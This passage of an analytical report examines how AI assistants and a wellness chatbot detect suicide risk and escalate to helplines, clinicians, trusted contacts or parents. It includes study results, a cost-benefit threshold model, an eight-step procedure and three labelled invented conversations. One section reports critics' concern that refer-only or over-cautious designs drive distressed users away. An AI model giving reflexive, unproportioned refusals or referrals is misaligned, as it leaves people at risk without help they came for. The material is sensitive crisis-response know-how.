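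| Notice to a chosen contact or parent | The contact or parent | That suicide or self-harm came up | ChatGPT's Trusted Contact |
| Outreach by a clinician | The clinician | That the user triggered an alert | Sona |

### Helplines and direct connections

The most common route to another person is a helpline shown on screen. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains that the app shows local helplines, which users can contact through one-click messages. The helplines come from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of crisis lines that Claude also uses. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude, a small AI model scans Claude conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and triggers a banner when it finds them. Fiction about suicide can also trigger the banner.

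Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* adds that users can make a safety plan in about five minutes with a free tool from the nonprofit Koko. Once a user has seen the banner, it does not reappear for about two hours. If the user gets worse in that time, only Claude's own reply can direct them to help. When Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude, Claude offered a way to call or text 988 from within the platform and kept to its safety advice when testers pushed back or changed the subject.

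*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a panel that Google introduced in Gemini in April 2026 for potential suicide or self-harm crises. The panel lets the user call, text or chat with a hotline in one touch, and this option stays on screen for the rest of the conversation. Google also promised $30 million over three years to help hotlines handle more people.

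This is the closest any of the three comes to a direct connection, but it mainly saves the user from looking up and dialling a number. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not share conversations with crisis lines, which protects people who want to stay anonymous but rules out a true handover. An assistant could partly make up for this by helping the user draft a first text to the crisis line, which the user could edit and send.

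### How Sona raises an alert

Sona is a generative AI chatbot for wellbeing that people can talk or type to. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested its alert system in two phases with separate groups of American adults. In the first phase, in April 2026, every alert started with a questionnaire:

1. The participant filled in the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question measure of depression. The last question asks how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Any answer above "not at all" raised an alert.
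2. The app told the participant that a member of the team would contact them, and gave them the 988 number. At the same moment, it posted a message in the clinicians' channel on Slack, a workplace chat service.
3. The first available clinician marked the message with an "eyes" emoji, so that colleagues knew somebody had taken the case, and telephoned the participant.
4. The clinician asked four screening questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. Anyone who answered yes to one of them was also asked about thoughts of killing themselves "right now". A yes to that question counted as acute risk.
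5. People who screened positive went on to a fuller safety assessment and, where needed, a safety plan.
6. If nobody answered the telephone, the clinician emailed a list of crisis services and tried up to three more times over the next three days.

The second phase, in July 2026, added alerts based on conversations. Sona was already supposed to ask a direct safety question when several indirect warning signs appeared together, such as hopelessness and feeling like a burden. Now a separate detector, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, read the full transcript after each conversation and raised an alert if it found evidence of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others. Clinicians also began sending text messages, and extended their cover from weekday working hours to 24 hours a day, five days a week.

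### Who responded

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants screened | 624 | 650 |
| Participants who triggered an alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26.5%) |
| Average time from alert to first outreach | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Longest time | 54 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Participants reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42.4%) |
| Risk assessments completed | 22 | 71 |
| Assessments showing acute risk | 0 | 1 |

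The second group triggered more alerts partly because the researchers recruited only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, and counted alerts over 30 days. Those 172 people triggered 284 alerts, 234 from the questionnaire and 50 from conversations. Text messages probably helped clinicians reach more of them, since 28 of the 98 successful contacts were by text. But clinicians also had more chances to reach people who triggered several alerts. Only two of the 56 people in the first phase who did not answer the telephone acknowledged the email.

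The 11-minute average makes the system look a little faster than it was. In the second phase, the researchers could calculate the time for only 91 of the 284 alerts. They also measured from when the system detected the risk, and the conversation detector ran only after the chat ended. If somebody mentioned suicide at the start of an hour-long conversation, that hour would not have been counted. Eight of the 50 conversation alerts came at the weekend, outside the clinicians' hours, and the study does not report how long those people waited.

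In the second phase, clinicians made 71 assessments of 53 people. Of these assessments, 30 were negative, 40 were positive without acute risk, and one was acute. A negative result may mean that the alert was a false alarm, or that the person had told the app something they did not want to repeat to a stranger. The one acute case is 1.4% of the assessments, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 7.6%. That rate describes only people who responded, and the 99 whom clinicians never reached could have been in more or less danger.

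The person at acute risk first triggered an alert at the start of the study. Clinicians telephoned, emailed and texted but could not reach them. Thirty days later the person triggered another alert and again did not answer the telephone, but replied to a text. They said they were having suicidal thoughts and had made concrete plans, and they declined a safety plan. The clinician could not reach the person's emergency contact, so asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. The service coordinated with local police, who met the person face to face. The person denied intending to die, received information about local services and did not go to hospital. The county service followed up afterwards.

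A month passed between that person's first alert and their first conversation with a clinician. The study cannot show whether they were already in acute danger at the time of the first alert, but services should not close a case just because a call goes unanswered.

Many of the people the clinicians could not reach were still talking to Sona. In the first phase, 48 of the 56 had at least one more conversation with it, for a total of 444. In the second phase, 55 of the 99 did. The chatbot could have asked them the screening questions itself, or asked how they would prefer to hear from somebody. Glasner and colleagues suggest something similar but note that researchers would have to evaluate it first.

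Most of the people clinicians did reach were already in care (18 of 25 in the first phase and 44 of 73 in the second). Glasner and colleagues suggest that contacting these people's existing therapist or doctor may be better than calling emergency services, when it is safe. This would suit the many people who confide in a chatbot while seeing a therapist, if they agree to it.

About half of those who had reported suicidal thoughts at the start and completed the questionnaire again after 30 days still reported them (25 of 47 in the first phase and 38 of 83 in the second). The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the outreach calls helped, made things worse or had no effect.

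### Why the detector's score flatters it

On an outside benchmark, the conversation detector flagged all 58 conversations with current, active suicidal ideation, a sensitivity of 100% (95% confidence interval 93.8% to 100%). It did not flag 307 of the 309 conversations without signs of a current crisis, a specificity of 99.4%.

The benchmark, CRADLE-Dialogue, is harder than these figures suggest. *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026) describes its 600 conversations, which GPT-5 generated from Reddit posts and four mental health professionals labelled turn by turn. The professionals marked an "alert" at the first ambiguous hint of a crisis and a "confirm" where the type of crisis became explicit.

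Glasner and colleagues' two groups contain 367 of the 600 conversations. The 233 left out include those with only an ambiguous hint of a current crisis and those in which someone wished to be dead but expressed no intent or plan. The 58 positive cases were the clearest ones, because *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) labels ideation as active only when there is explicit intent, a method or preparation.

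A detector usually looks better when its test leaves out the cases between the two groups. If the researchers had added 80 conversations with passive ideation and the detector had flagged 60, its sensitivity would have fallen from 100% to 86% (118 of 138). Sona's clinicians would want to hear about those people, since the app's own questionnaire alerts clinicians to passive thoughts.

Other models also did worst on ambiguous hints. In Byun and colleagues' tests, the open model gpt-oss-120b gave no label to 127 of the 237 hints, and every model scored higher when the researchers counted only explicit disclosures. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model at finding the exact turn where a risk emerged, scored 57 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. It scored 70 when it only had to label the whole conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 is newer and may do better, but Glasner and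 colleagues did not report how it handled these cases.

Their check on Sona's own users had a similar gap. Clinicians looked for missed cases only in the conversations of people whom the questionnaire or detector had already flagged, and found none that needed an alert for active ideation. Both tools could have missed someone who hid their thoughts on the questionnaire and hinted at them in a chat. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how many disclosures the detector missed.

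### Why the results may not carry over to ChatGPT or Claude

Sona is a dedicated wellness app, and its users had agreed to take part in research. They came from Prolific and CloudResearch, websites where people are paid to join studies, and most had jobs. They had given the team a telephone number and an emergency contact, and the app had warned them that a clinician might call. Someone who opens a general-purpose assistant to fix a spreadsheet and ends up writing about suicide has usually not agreed to take part in research, provided these contact details or been warned about a call.

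Because of these differences, a general-purpose assistant would probably reach fewer than 42% of users by the same method. People may well be less likely to answer a call from an unknown number on behalf of a technology company. On the other hand, study participants who feel fairly well may ignore a call they would have taken in a crisis.

The researchers list their affiliation as Digital Therapeutics, Inc, apparently the company behind Sona. They report unflattering results, including how many people they failed to reach, but a team without a stake in the product should repeat the work. The interviews deserve particular caution. Each of the seven participants received $50, and all had spoken to a clinician, so nobody who had avoided the calls was interviewed about why.

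### Trusted Contact

General-purpose assistants have so far mostly relied on friends and relatives to reach out to the user. The main example is Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched for adult ChatGPT users on 7 May 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). A user names one adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If they decline or don't respond, the user can choose somebody else.

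When automated monitoring detects a serious concern about suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their trusted contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact themselves. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send a notice. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a user's conversation goes to these reviewers only after the user has seen the warning.

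The warning is one of the better parts of the design because it lets users tell the contact in their own words. But it may frighten some users into closing the app before anyone has asked whether they are safe.

The notice includes the user's name and a statement that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern. It also includes a request to check in, but no details from the chat. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the contact to ask the user directly about suicide and about any plan to act soon. A contact who cannot reach the user should try another way or ask somebody else who may be able to check, and should call emergency services if the danger seems immediate.

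A friend with no training therefore has to do the triage without knowing what alarmed the reviewers. The notice reads much the same whether the user described a passing thought or an intention to die that night. OpenAI could indicate urgency without revealing anything the user wrote, for instance by adding "please try to reach them tonight". Even this would disclose more than some people want, so users could choose the wording when they set up the feature.

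OpenAI describes Trusted Contact as a support feature and warns users not to rely on it for safety. The one hour for review is longer than Sona's clinicians take, and the contact then has to notice the message and find the user. The feature also depends on a single person, and in Sona's one acute case the emergency contact could not be reached.

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) found that many users would never come across it. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen the feature mentioned. A colleague who opened a new account did not see it during sign-up. When the reporter asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, it suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to users who type about suicidal thoughts and serious distress. The company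 reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

A moment of distress is a poor time to ask someone to fill in a form and wait for a friend to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, had heard similar views in focus groups. People who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly.

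Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that Trusted Contact would reach people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, because they often believe they are a burden. Many of the adults Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed had nobody they trusted to talk to. The feature will probably work best for people who already have someone to call and have told that person about their suicidal thoughts.

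### Alerts to parents

The first alerts were about teenagers. OpenAI announced them in *Introducing parental controls* (September 2025), after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company (heise online, *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*). Alerts are on by default once a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Trained staff review what the system detects and contact the parent if they see signs of acute distress. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false alarms and preferred that to staying silent. It was also working out when to involve emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

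Parents cannot read the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent is told. This makes it hard for a teenager to leave unnoticed, or to leave safely if the parent is the problem.

There is little independent evidence that the alerts arrive. For *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, Nelson (2026) sent repeated, explicit messages from a linked teenage account and received no alert. She was writing for a company that sells monitoring software to parents and so had a reason to want OpenAI's system to fail. The reviewers may also have recognised the messages as a test. Still, her result is a reason for parents not to assume that their child is safe because they haven't received an alert.

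Meta has set a lower threshold than OpenAI for alerting another person. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes alerts for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Staff review every conversation the system flags, and if the teenager's intent is unclear, they alert the parent. The alerts began in July 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Meta's alerts will catch some teenagers whom OpenAI's "acute distress" standard would miss, but they will also worry more parents whose children are in no danger.

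Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with its assistant suggests that an adult or teenager may be at imminent risk. The company already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in a year. Meta did not report how many of those people were in danger or what happened when help arrived.

Google may soon follow with parental alerts. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, reported on 6 November that the company appeared to be building them for Gemini, which then had no way to report a child's chats to parents. Anthropic's published protocol for suicide and self-harm does not describe notifying another person, and the company does not allow anyone under 18 to use Claude.

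| Assistant | Helpline feature | Alerts about adults | Alerts about teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Local helplines with one-click messages | Trusted Contact, if the user sets it up | To a linked parent, on by default |
| Claude | Banner with local helplines and a safety plan | None described | No users under 18 allowed |
| Gemini | One-touch call, text or chat | None described | Apparently in development |
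| Meta AI | Directs teenagers to helplines | Emergency services, in development | To parents who use Instagram supervision |

### Privacy, unsafe contacts and silence

An alert reveals something the user may have told nobody else. Leaving out the transcript limits the damage, but the fact that the user discussed suicide is often the most sensitive part. A false alarm can still reveal that fact, or make the contact suspect something untrue, and the user cannot undo either. Company staff may also read the conversation before deciding whether to send an alert. With hundreds of millions of users, even a very accurate detector would send staff many conversations from people in no danger.

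Adults who choose their own contact can avoid naming someone dangerous. But a controlling partner could insist on being named, and a contact who was safe when chosen may not be safe later. OpenAI lets users change or remove a contact at any time, though a person in crisis may not remember whom they chose.

Teenagers have less choice about who is alerted. Some are in crisis because of what a parent is doing, and child abuse is one of the crises in Byun and colleagues' benchmark. Alerting that parent could make the danger worse. OpenAI and Meta describe human review before a parent alert, but neither describes a check on whether the parent is safe or a way to send the alert to another adult. Reviewers could look for mentions of violence or fear at home before contacting a parent, and a teenager could name a relative or school counsellor in advance.

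Alerts can also stop people from disclosing. Glasner and colleagues think some participants may have kept suicidal thoughts to themselves because the app had warned them that a clinician might call. They also think some who did not answer may have been avoiding the call. Fear of a forced rescue already leads some people to hold back from crisis text lines and professionals.

Nobody has the numbers needed to judge this trade-off. Suppose that 100 people would tell an assistant about serious suicidal thoughts if it never alerted anyone. After the company introduces alerts, 20 of them stop disclosing, and clinicians reach 42% of the other 80. About 34 people would speak to a clinician because of the alerts, while 20 would hide thoughts they would otherwise have told the assistant. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much the calls help and whether the 20 who stop disclosing are the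 ones in most danger.

Many of Sona's users kept chatting after an alert, but the study did not measure whether they became more guarded. Several of those interviewed liked knowing that a person was behind the app. Some were surprised by the call although they remembered the warning, and one was uneasy about giving emergency contact numbers to a stranger who had rung without notice. Interviewees suggested a separate page at sign-up, outside the terms of service, stating plainly that somebody might call. Glasner and colleagues also suggest keeping direct calls for more serious disclosures, which might make people less afraid to mention milder ones.

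## When should an assistant escalate, and by which steps?

An assistant should take low-risk steps, such as asking about suicide or giving a crisis line, even on slight suspicion that someone is in danger. It should take intrusive steps, such as alerting a relative, only when the person is probably in danger. How much suspicion each step requires depends on how much it would help if the person is in danger and how much harm it would do if they are not.

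### The threshold

If the probability that a person is in danger is p, the expected gain from escalating is pB − (1 − p)C, where B is the benefit of escalating a true case and C is the loss from escalating a false one. The gain is positive when p is greater than C/(B + C).

If B is 100 times C, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, so escalating is worthwhile even if 98 of every 100 alarms are false. B shrinks if the step often fails. Sona's clinicians reached only 42% of the people who triggered alerts. At that rate, B falls to 42C and the threshold rises to 1/43, or about 2.3%. A service that reaches more people can justify acting on weaker signs.

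Nobody has measured B or C for any of these steps, and the threshold depends heavily on both. It is about 9% if B is ten times C, and 0.1% if B is a thousand times C. The values below are invented, but they show why one threshold cannot work for every step.

| Step | Benefit if right | Cost if wrong | Escalate above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly about suicide | 20 | 0.05 | 0.25% |
| Give a local crisis line | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
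| Alert a chosen contact | 40 | 4 | 9% |
| Send police without consent | 100 | 50 | 33% |

On these numbers, an assistant doesn't need to ask every user about suicide, because the average ChatGPT user has a 0.15% chance of showing suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which is below even the lowest threshold. A single bleak remark could be enough to raise a user's chance above that threshold.

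Anthropic would rather show its crisis banner to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does, and users can dismiss the banner. At OpenAI, trained staff review a case before the company notifies a trusted contact. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police when they wrote *AI and Suicide Prevention*, but Meta has since said it is building a way to contact emergency services.

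A direct question is especially valuable because the answer changes p. Suppose that 2% of people who write a certain kind of hopeless message are thinking of killing themselves. If asked, 70% of them say so, and 1% of the others say yes by mistake or as a joke. Someone who says yes has a 59% chance of actually thinking of suicide, which is high enough to justify any step in the table. Someone who says no still has a 0.6% chance, because 30% of those at risk hide it. That is just enough to justify mentioning a crisis line once, but far too low to justify alerting anybody.

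### Why most alarms would be false

Sona's conversation detector had a specificity of 99.4% (95% confidence interval 97.7% to 99.8%). We can apply that specificity to a hypothetical detector that monitors 800 million weekly users, 0.15% of whom are at risk, and misses none of them.

| Each week | Specificity 99.4% | Specificity 97.7% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| False alarms | 4.8 million | 18.4 million |
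| Alarms that are right | 1 in 5 | 1 in 16 |
| Staff time at 20 minutes a case | 2.0 million hours | 6.5 million hours |
| Staff working 40 hours a week | 50,000 | 163,000 |

ChatGPT has since grown to 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). If the rate of risk has not changed, the figures for alarms, hours and staff all rise by half, while the proportion of correct alarms stays the same.

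This calculation is only an illustration, because it applies an error rate for single conversations to whole users. Someone who has ten conversations a week gives the detector ten chances to be wrong. If those errors were independent, 5.8% of users without any risk would trigger an alarm each week, and only about one alarm in 40 would be right. But the test conversations came from posts about mental health, and a request for a recipe should be much easier to classify correctly. Specificity would have to reach 99.85% for half of the alarms to be right. The calculation also assumes perfect sensitivity, which the detector achieved only on the clearest cases.

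The formula applies to each case separately, so it doesn't account for a shortage of clinicians. Even if only one alarm in 16 is correct, that is about 6%, well above the 2.3% threshold, so under the formula a clinician should seemingly ring everybody. But a clinician who is ringing somebody in no danger cannot ring somebody else, and a team of 1,000 could handle only 120,000 cases a week, or 2% of the alarms in the better column. When staff are that scarce, the threshold for using their time depends on how many cases they can take, and the company has to rank the alarms.

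The assistant has no such queue. It can ask six million people a question using few extra resources and pass on only those whose answers are worrying, as NHS 111's call handlers screen calls before a clinician rings back. But a second assessment can also downgrade people who are very ill, as it did at NHS 111, so a "no" to the assistant's question should lower the urgency but not rule out a crisis.

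### A procedure in eight steps

Triage services and crisis lines suggest an order for the steps in the conversation. The last column shows how much of each step is based on evidence from AI systems.

| Step | What the assistant does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | Picks up direct and indirect signs, including earlier ones | Tests of AI systems, mostly by companies |
| 2. Ask directly | Asks whether the person is thinking of killing themselves | Inference from crisis lines |
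| 3. Ask about intent and present safety | Asks whether they might act now, and whether they are alone | Inference from clinical screening |
| 4. Match the step to the answer | Chooses between support, prompt care and emergency help | Clinical scales, and one simulated test of AI |
| 5. Give local, usable help | Names a service the person can reach by a route they will use | Tests of AI show failures, but the benefit is inferred |
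| 6. Check what the person will do | Agrees a first action and helps with it | Inference from crisis calls |
| 7. Safety-net | Explains which changes mean getting help sooner, and how | Inference from telephone triage and safety planning |
| 8. Return to it later | Asks again before the conversation ends and at the next one | Inference from crisis line follow-up |

**Notice.** A single message is often ambiguous. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks for the same supportive response to indirect remarks, such as that everyone would be better off without the user, as to explicit ones. Glasner and colleagues explain that Sona asks its safety question in response to a combination of signs, which include giving away possessions and sudden calm after depression. Signs may also be spread over several days. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context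 in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long conversations after updates that included training on gradual warning signs. Across separate conversations, the improvement was 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the percentages do not show how many unsafe responses remain.

**An assistant should ask directly about risk.** *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published model for this escalation procedure. It adapts gatekeeper training to chatbots, and its first principle is to ask users directly about their level of risk and respond in proportion. OpenAI's Model Spec is weaker on this point because its sample reply to a user who says they might kill themselves, though kind and with two crisis services listed,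 never asks whether the person intends to act. However, *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* points out that patients may not answer such questions truthfully.

**The assistant should ask about intent and present safety.** In *Comprehensive artificial intelligence-assisted mental health program for university students in China (CAMPUS)*, a trial protocol, a professional asks about current thoughts, intent, plan, access to means, preparation, past behaviour and the person's ability to stay safe. An assistant probably can't get through that list with someone in distress. The most useful questions are whether the person might act on the thoughts today, whether they have already done something to hurt themselves, and whether anyone is with them. It should also ask whether they have a plan, but it doesn't need the details.

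**The step should match the person's answer.** *Beyond the Flag* (2026) describes a range of responses, from supportive conversation and safety planning for passive ideation to same-day evaluation and emergency services for the most serious cases. A system that cannot tell these cases apart either treats every disclosure as an emergency or gives too little help to the people in most danger. The levels below combine that range with the UK triage scale.

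| What the person says | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Distressed, but not suicidal | Help with the problem and mention a crisis line once |
| Wishes to be dead, with no thought of killing themselves | Offer a safety plan, a crisis line and help with booking an appointment |
| Thinks of killing themselves, with no plan or intent to act now | Suggest a crisis line now and an assessment within 24 hours, and start a safety plan |
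| Has a clear plan or the means, but does not intend to act now | Suggest a crisis line now and a face-to-face assessment within 4 hours, with someone staying nearby |
| May act soon, has already begun, or cannot say they are safe | Direct them to emergency services at once and get another person to them |

Human services set different thresholds for escalating. *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment* describes a study in which young people rated their urge to kill themselves from 0 to 10. Those who answered 5 or less received a list of crisis resources, and those who answered 6 to 8 also received a message about seeking support. If someone answered 9 or 10, staff telephoned within 12 hours, and notified an emergency contact if they could not get through within two hours of trying. An assistant should not copy these cut-offs, because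 someone at 5 might well need more than a list.

**The assistant should give local, usable help.** *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (Knysh and Pohrebniak, 2026) scored six AI mental health and companion apps on how easily a user could find and use crisis support. They averaged 24.9 out of 65. Several apps had broken links to outside websites, and resources were often hidden behind the chat. Anyone who has trouble thinking clearly may give up after one dead link, so the assistant should give only one or two working options.

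**The assistant should check what the person will do.** In a study by Mishara and Daigle, cited by Knysh and Pohrebniak, a directive style of talking to suicidal callers improved mood more than a purely reflective one and led to more concrete commitments by the end of the call. For an assistant, this could mean asking "What will you do first?" and then helping the person write the message or rehearse the call. No trial has tested whether this makes people more likely to follow through.

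The strongest figure for safety-netting comes from a study of 1,640 patients at five American veterans' hospitals, which Knysh and Pohrebniak also summarise. Patients who made a safety plan and then received follow-up calls were about 45% less likely to show suicidal behaviour over six months than those who had usual care. The study was not randomised, and most users of an assistant get no follow-up calls, so a plan made in a chat may help much less.

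An assistant should follow up after a crisis. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* asks companies to send young people a caring message 24 to 72 hours afterward. An assistant that cannot message first can ask about the crisis at the start of the next conversation. Any notification should be neutral, since other people may see the user's screen.

### A simulated test of the approach

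*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing several of these steps together. In the system it tests, a small model reads each message along with the earlier ones and flags possible danger. A second model checks whether the danger is real, or whether the user was exaggerating or describing something long past. If it is real, the system gives the assistant instructions for an escalation based on clinical guidelines.

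Five licensed psychologists, who did not know there were two versions, rated 662 simulated conversations. Proper escalation meant a clear and proportionate response that covered safety questions, crisis resources, urgency and follow-up.

| Assistant | Proper escalation without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 62.9% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.3% | 87.5% |

These are estimates from a statistical model, and they also cover threats to harm others. The gain suggests that a written procedure can change what an assistant does without retraining it. But the psychologists agreed only moderately about what counted as proper escalation, and most of the researchers work for Sword Health, a digital health company. In 20.8% of the unsafe conversations, the system raised its first alarm at least two turns after the point where the psychologists saw danger. The patients were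 simulated, and a real patient might leave during that delay.

### Three invented conversations

**Ambiguous hopelessness.** A man asks for help with a household budget. After the third version he writes, "Honestly, what's the point of any of this." He could be talking about the budget. The assistant says that it sounds exhausting and asks, "Do you mean the budget, or are you having thoughts of killing yourself?"

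"God, no," he replies. "I'm just sick of owing people money." The assistant accepts his answer. It adds one sentence saying that crisis lines also talk to people worn down by money worries, then goes back to the budget, starting with the debt that frightens him most. It suggests a free debt adviser and offers to help him prepare for the call. When they finish, it asks how he feels about the evening ahead. If he had said he would rather not wake up tomorrow, the assistant would have put the budget aside and asked whether he might do anything to end his life.

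**Active ideation without intent.** A student in Ohio writes that she has thought about killing herself most nights this month. The assistant doesn't need to ask whether she is thinking about suicide, so it thanks her for telling it and asks, "Do you think you might act on those thoughts tonight?" She says no, the thoughts just keep coming. She has no plan and has done nothing to prepare, and her roommate is next door.

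On the UK scale, she should see a clinician within 24 hours. The assistant says that this deserves help by tomorrow, not at the end of term, and that she can call or text 988 tonight. She prefers to text. When the assistant asks what she would like to do first, she decides to text now and contact the campus counselling service in the morning. The assistant helps her write two sentences for each.

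They then list the signs that a bad night is coming, what has helped before, and who she could wake. The assistant asks whether there is anything in her room she would feel safer without, and whether her roommate could look after it. "If you start to feel you might act on the thoughts, don't wait for the morning," it says. "Call 988, or 911 if you're in immediate danger, and wake your roommate." Before she leaves, it asks again whether she is safe tonight. When she comes back two days later for help with an essay, it asks once whether she was able to see someone.

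**Stated imminent intent.** A man in Manchester writes that he is going to kill himself tonight. Emergency help must now come before the questions, so the assistant replies: "I'm really glad you told me. Please call 999 now. Have you already done anything to hurt yourself? Is anyone near you?" If he has hurt himself, the assistant should focus only on getting an ambulance to him.

He has not, but he refuses to ring anyone. His brother is asleep upstairs. The assistant asks him to leave the room, move away from anything he could use to hurt himself, and wake his brother. It gives him the words to say: "I'm not safe tonight. Please stay with me and call 999." It keeps its messages short and doesn't start a safety plan or explore why he feels this way. When the brother takes the phone, the assistant tells him to ring 999, stay in the same room and keep anything dangerous out of reach.

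If the man stops typing, the assistant can do nothing more by itself. A company that offers alerts should use them at this level and tell the user, as long as the contact is safe. It should not let him think that help is coming when nobody has sent it.

### Location, age, other people, fiction and research

An assistant needs to know which country the person is in to name the right service. If the app has an approximate location, it should pass it to the model so that the written reply and the banner name the same service. Otherwise the assistant can ask for the country while telling the person to ring their local emergency number, which is 911 in the United States and Canada and 112 in much of Europe. It should ask for their exact location only if someone is going to them.

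Involving an adult helps more when the user is a minor, because the adult can stay with them and arrange care. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) puts teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and applies the under-18 experience when the company is unsure of a user's age. An assistant should ask, "Which adult would you feel safe telling?" rather than assume it is a parent. Kaveladze and colleagues limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents, and think younger children need stricter safeguards.

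A worried friend or relative can knock on the door or give an ambulance crew an address, which the assistant cannot do. The assistant should ask whether the person they are worried about is in danger now and whether anyone is with them, then help the friend ask that person directly about suicide. *A suicide safety protocol with vulnerable populations with chronic physical health conditions* describes non-specialist counsellors working with displaced people from Myanmar, who asked families to keep watch over those at high risk. Because a frightened friend usually has no supervisor to consult, as those counsellors did, the assistant should also suggest that the friend ring a crisis line for advice. Anthropic designed its detection to cover people seeking help for somebody else.

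Fiction about suicide is usually just fiction. A dismissible banner does little harm, but a novelist shouldn't have to answer personal questions before getting help with a chapter. The assistant should ask "Is any of this about you?" when the details start to match the user's own life, or when a farewell letter has no story around it. That question is enough, and if the user says yes, the assistant can set the writing aside for now.

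When a user asks about suicide for research, an assistant should decide separately what to answer and whether to ask about the user's safety. Statistics, warning signs and prevention policy are safe to discuss with anyone, but instructions for suicide are unsafe whatever the stated purpose. Assistants differ in how they respond to the questions in between, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 responded directly to 30 suicide-related questions 67.6% of the time on average, and Gemini 3 Flash 22.0%. A student's request for national suicide rates needs no escalation, but a stated research purpose doesn't prove that the user is safe. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by a writer who was suicidal when he told a chatbot that his questions were for research.

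### Should assistants only refer?

Some companies publish a much shorter procedure. Under Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), its assistant Pi acknowledges the distress, encourages the user to seek support and directs them to local services. There are good reasons to stop there. Common Sense Media argues that a general assistant cannot reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* adds that no assessment predicts suicide well, and that guidance written for conversations between people may not suit a machine. The CAMPUS researchers will keep AI out of real-time safety decisions.

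An assistant that only refers people elsewhere is still doing triage, but with less information. It has to choose between a helpline, an appointment and an ambulance. If it doesn't ask about intent, it can only guess, or list all three and leave the choice to the person in crisis. Most people also do not follow a referral. Saltz and Leibowicz conclude that ending the conversation with a crisis number is not necessarily adequate support. Kaveladze and colleagues call such designs unacceptable because they protect the developer from liability while denying help to people who may have no other listener. They base this on argument rather than a trial, and several of them have worked for Microsoft, which makes an assistant, or for a company that sells suicide prevention training.

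Gatekeeper courses teach teachers to ask whether someone is safe and to stay while they contact help. The objection does set a sensible limit, because diagnosing an illness, treating it, or telling somebody that they are not at risk requires a clinician. An assistant should never declare a person safe because they answered "no" to a question about risk.

### Does caution drive people away?

Escalating too readily probably drives some people away. Kaveladze and colleagues give the example of a teenager who opens up for the first time, receives a standard helpline message, and decides not to try again. Knysh and Pohrebniak warn that frequent false alarms could teach users to ignore safety messages. People already tell crisis services less because they fear the police.

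This objection concerns C, the harm done by a false alarm, which the formula already includes. If an unwanted helpline message does ten times the harm assumed in the first table, the threshold for sending one rises from 0.5% to about 4.8%. The man with the budget, who is at 0.6% after saying no, should then hear nothing about crisis lines, but the student should still get the helpline number. The objection therefore changes how an assistant should respond to weak signs but hardly affects its response to a clear disclosure.

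Companies could estimate this downside by randomly varying the wording of the first question, or whether a helpline message follows a "no", among adults with weak signs of risk. They could then track who keeps talking and who later seeks help. Until someone does this, the safest approach is for the assistant to ask a short question in ordinary words, believe the answer enough to continue with what the person came for, and explain to them any alert to other people before it can be sent.

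## Who is accountable when a first contact fails, and how are failures learned from?

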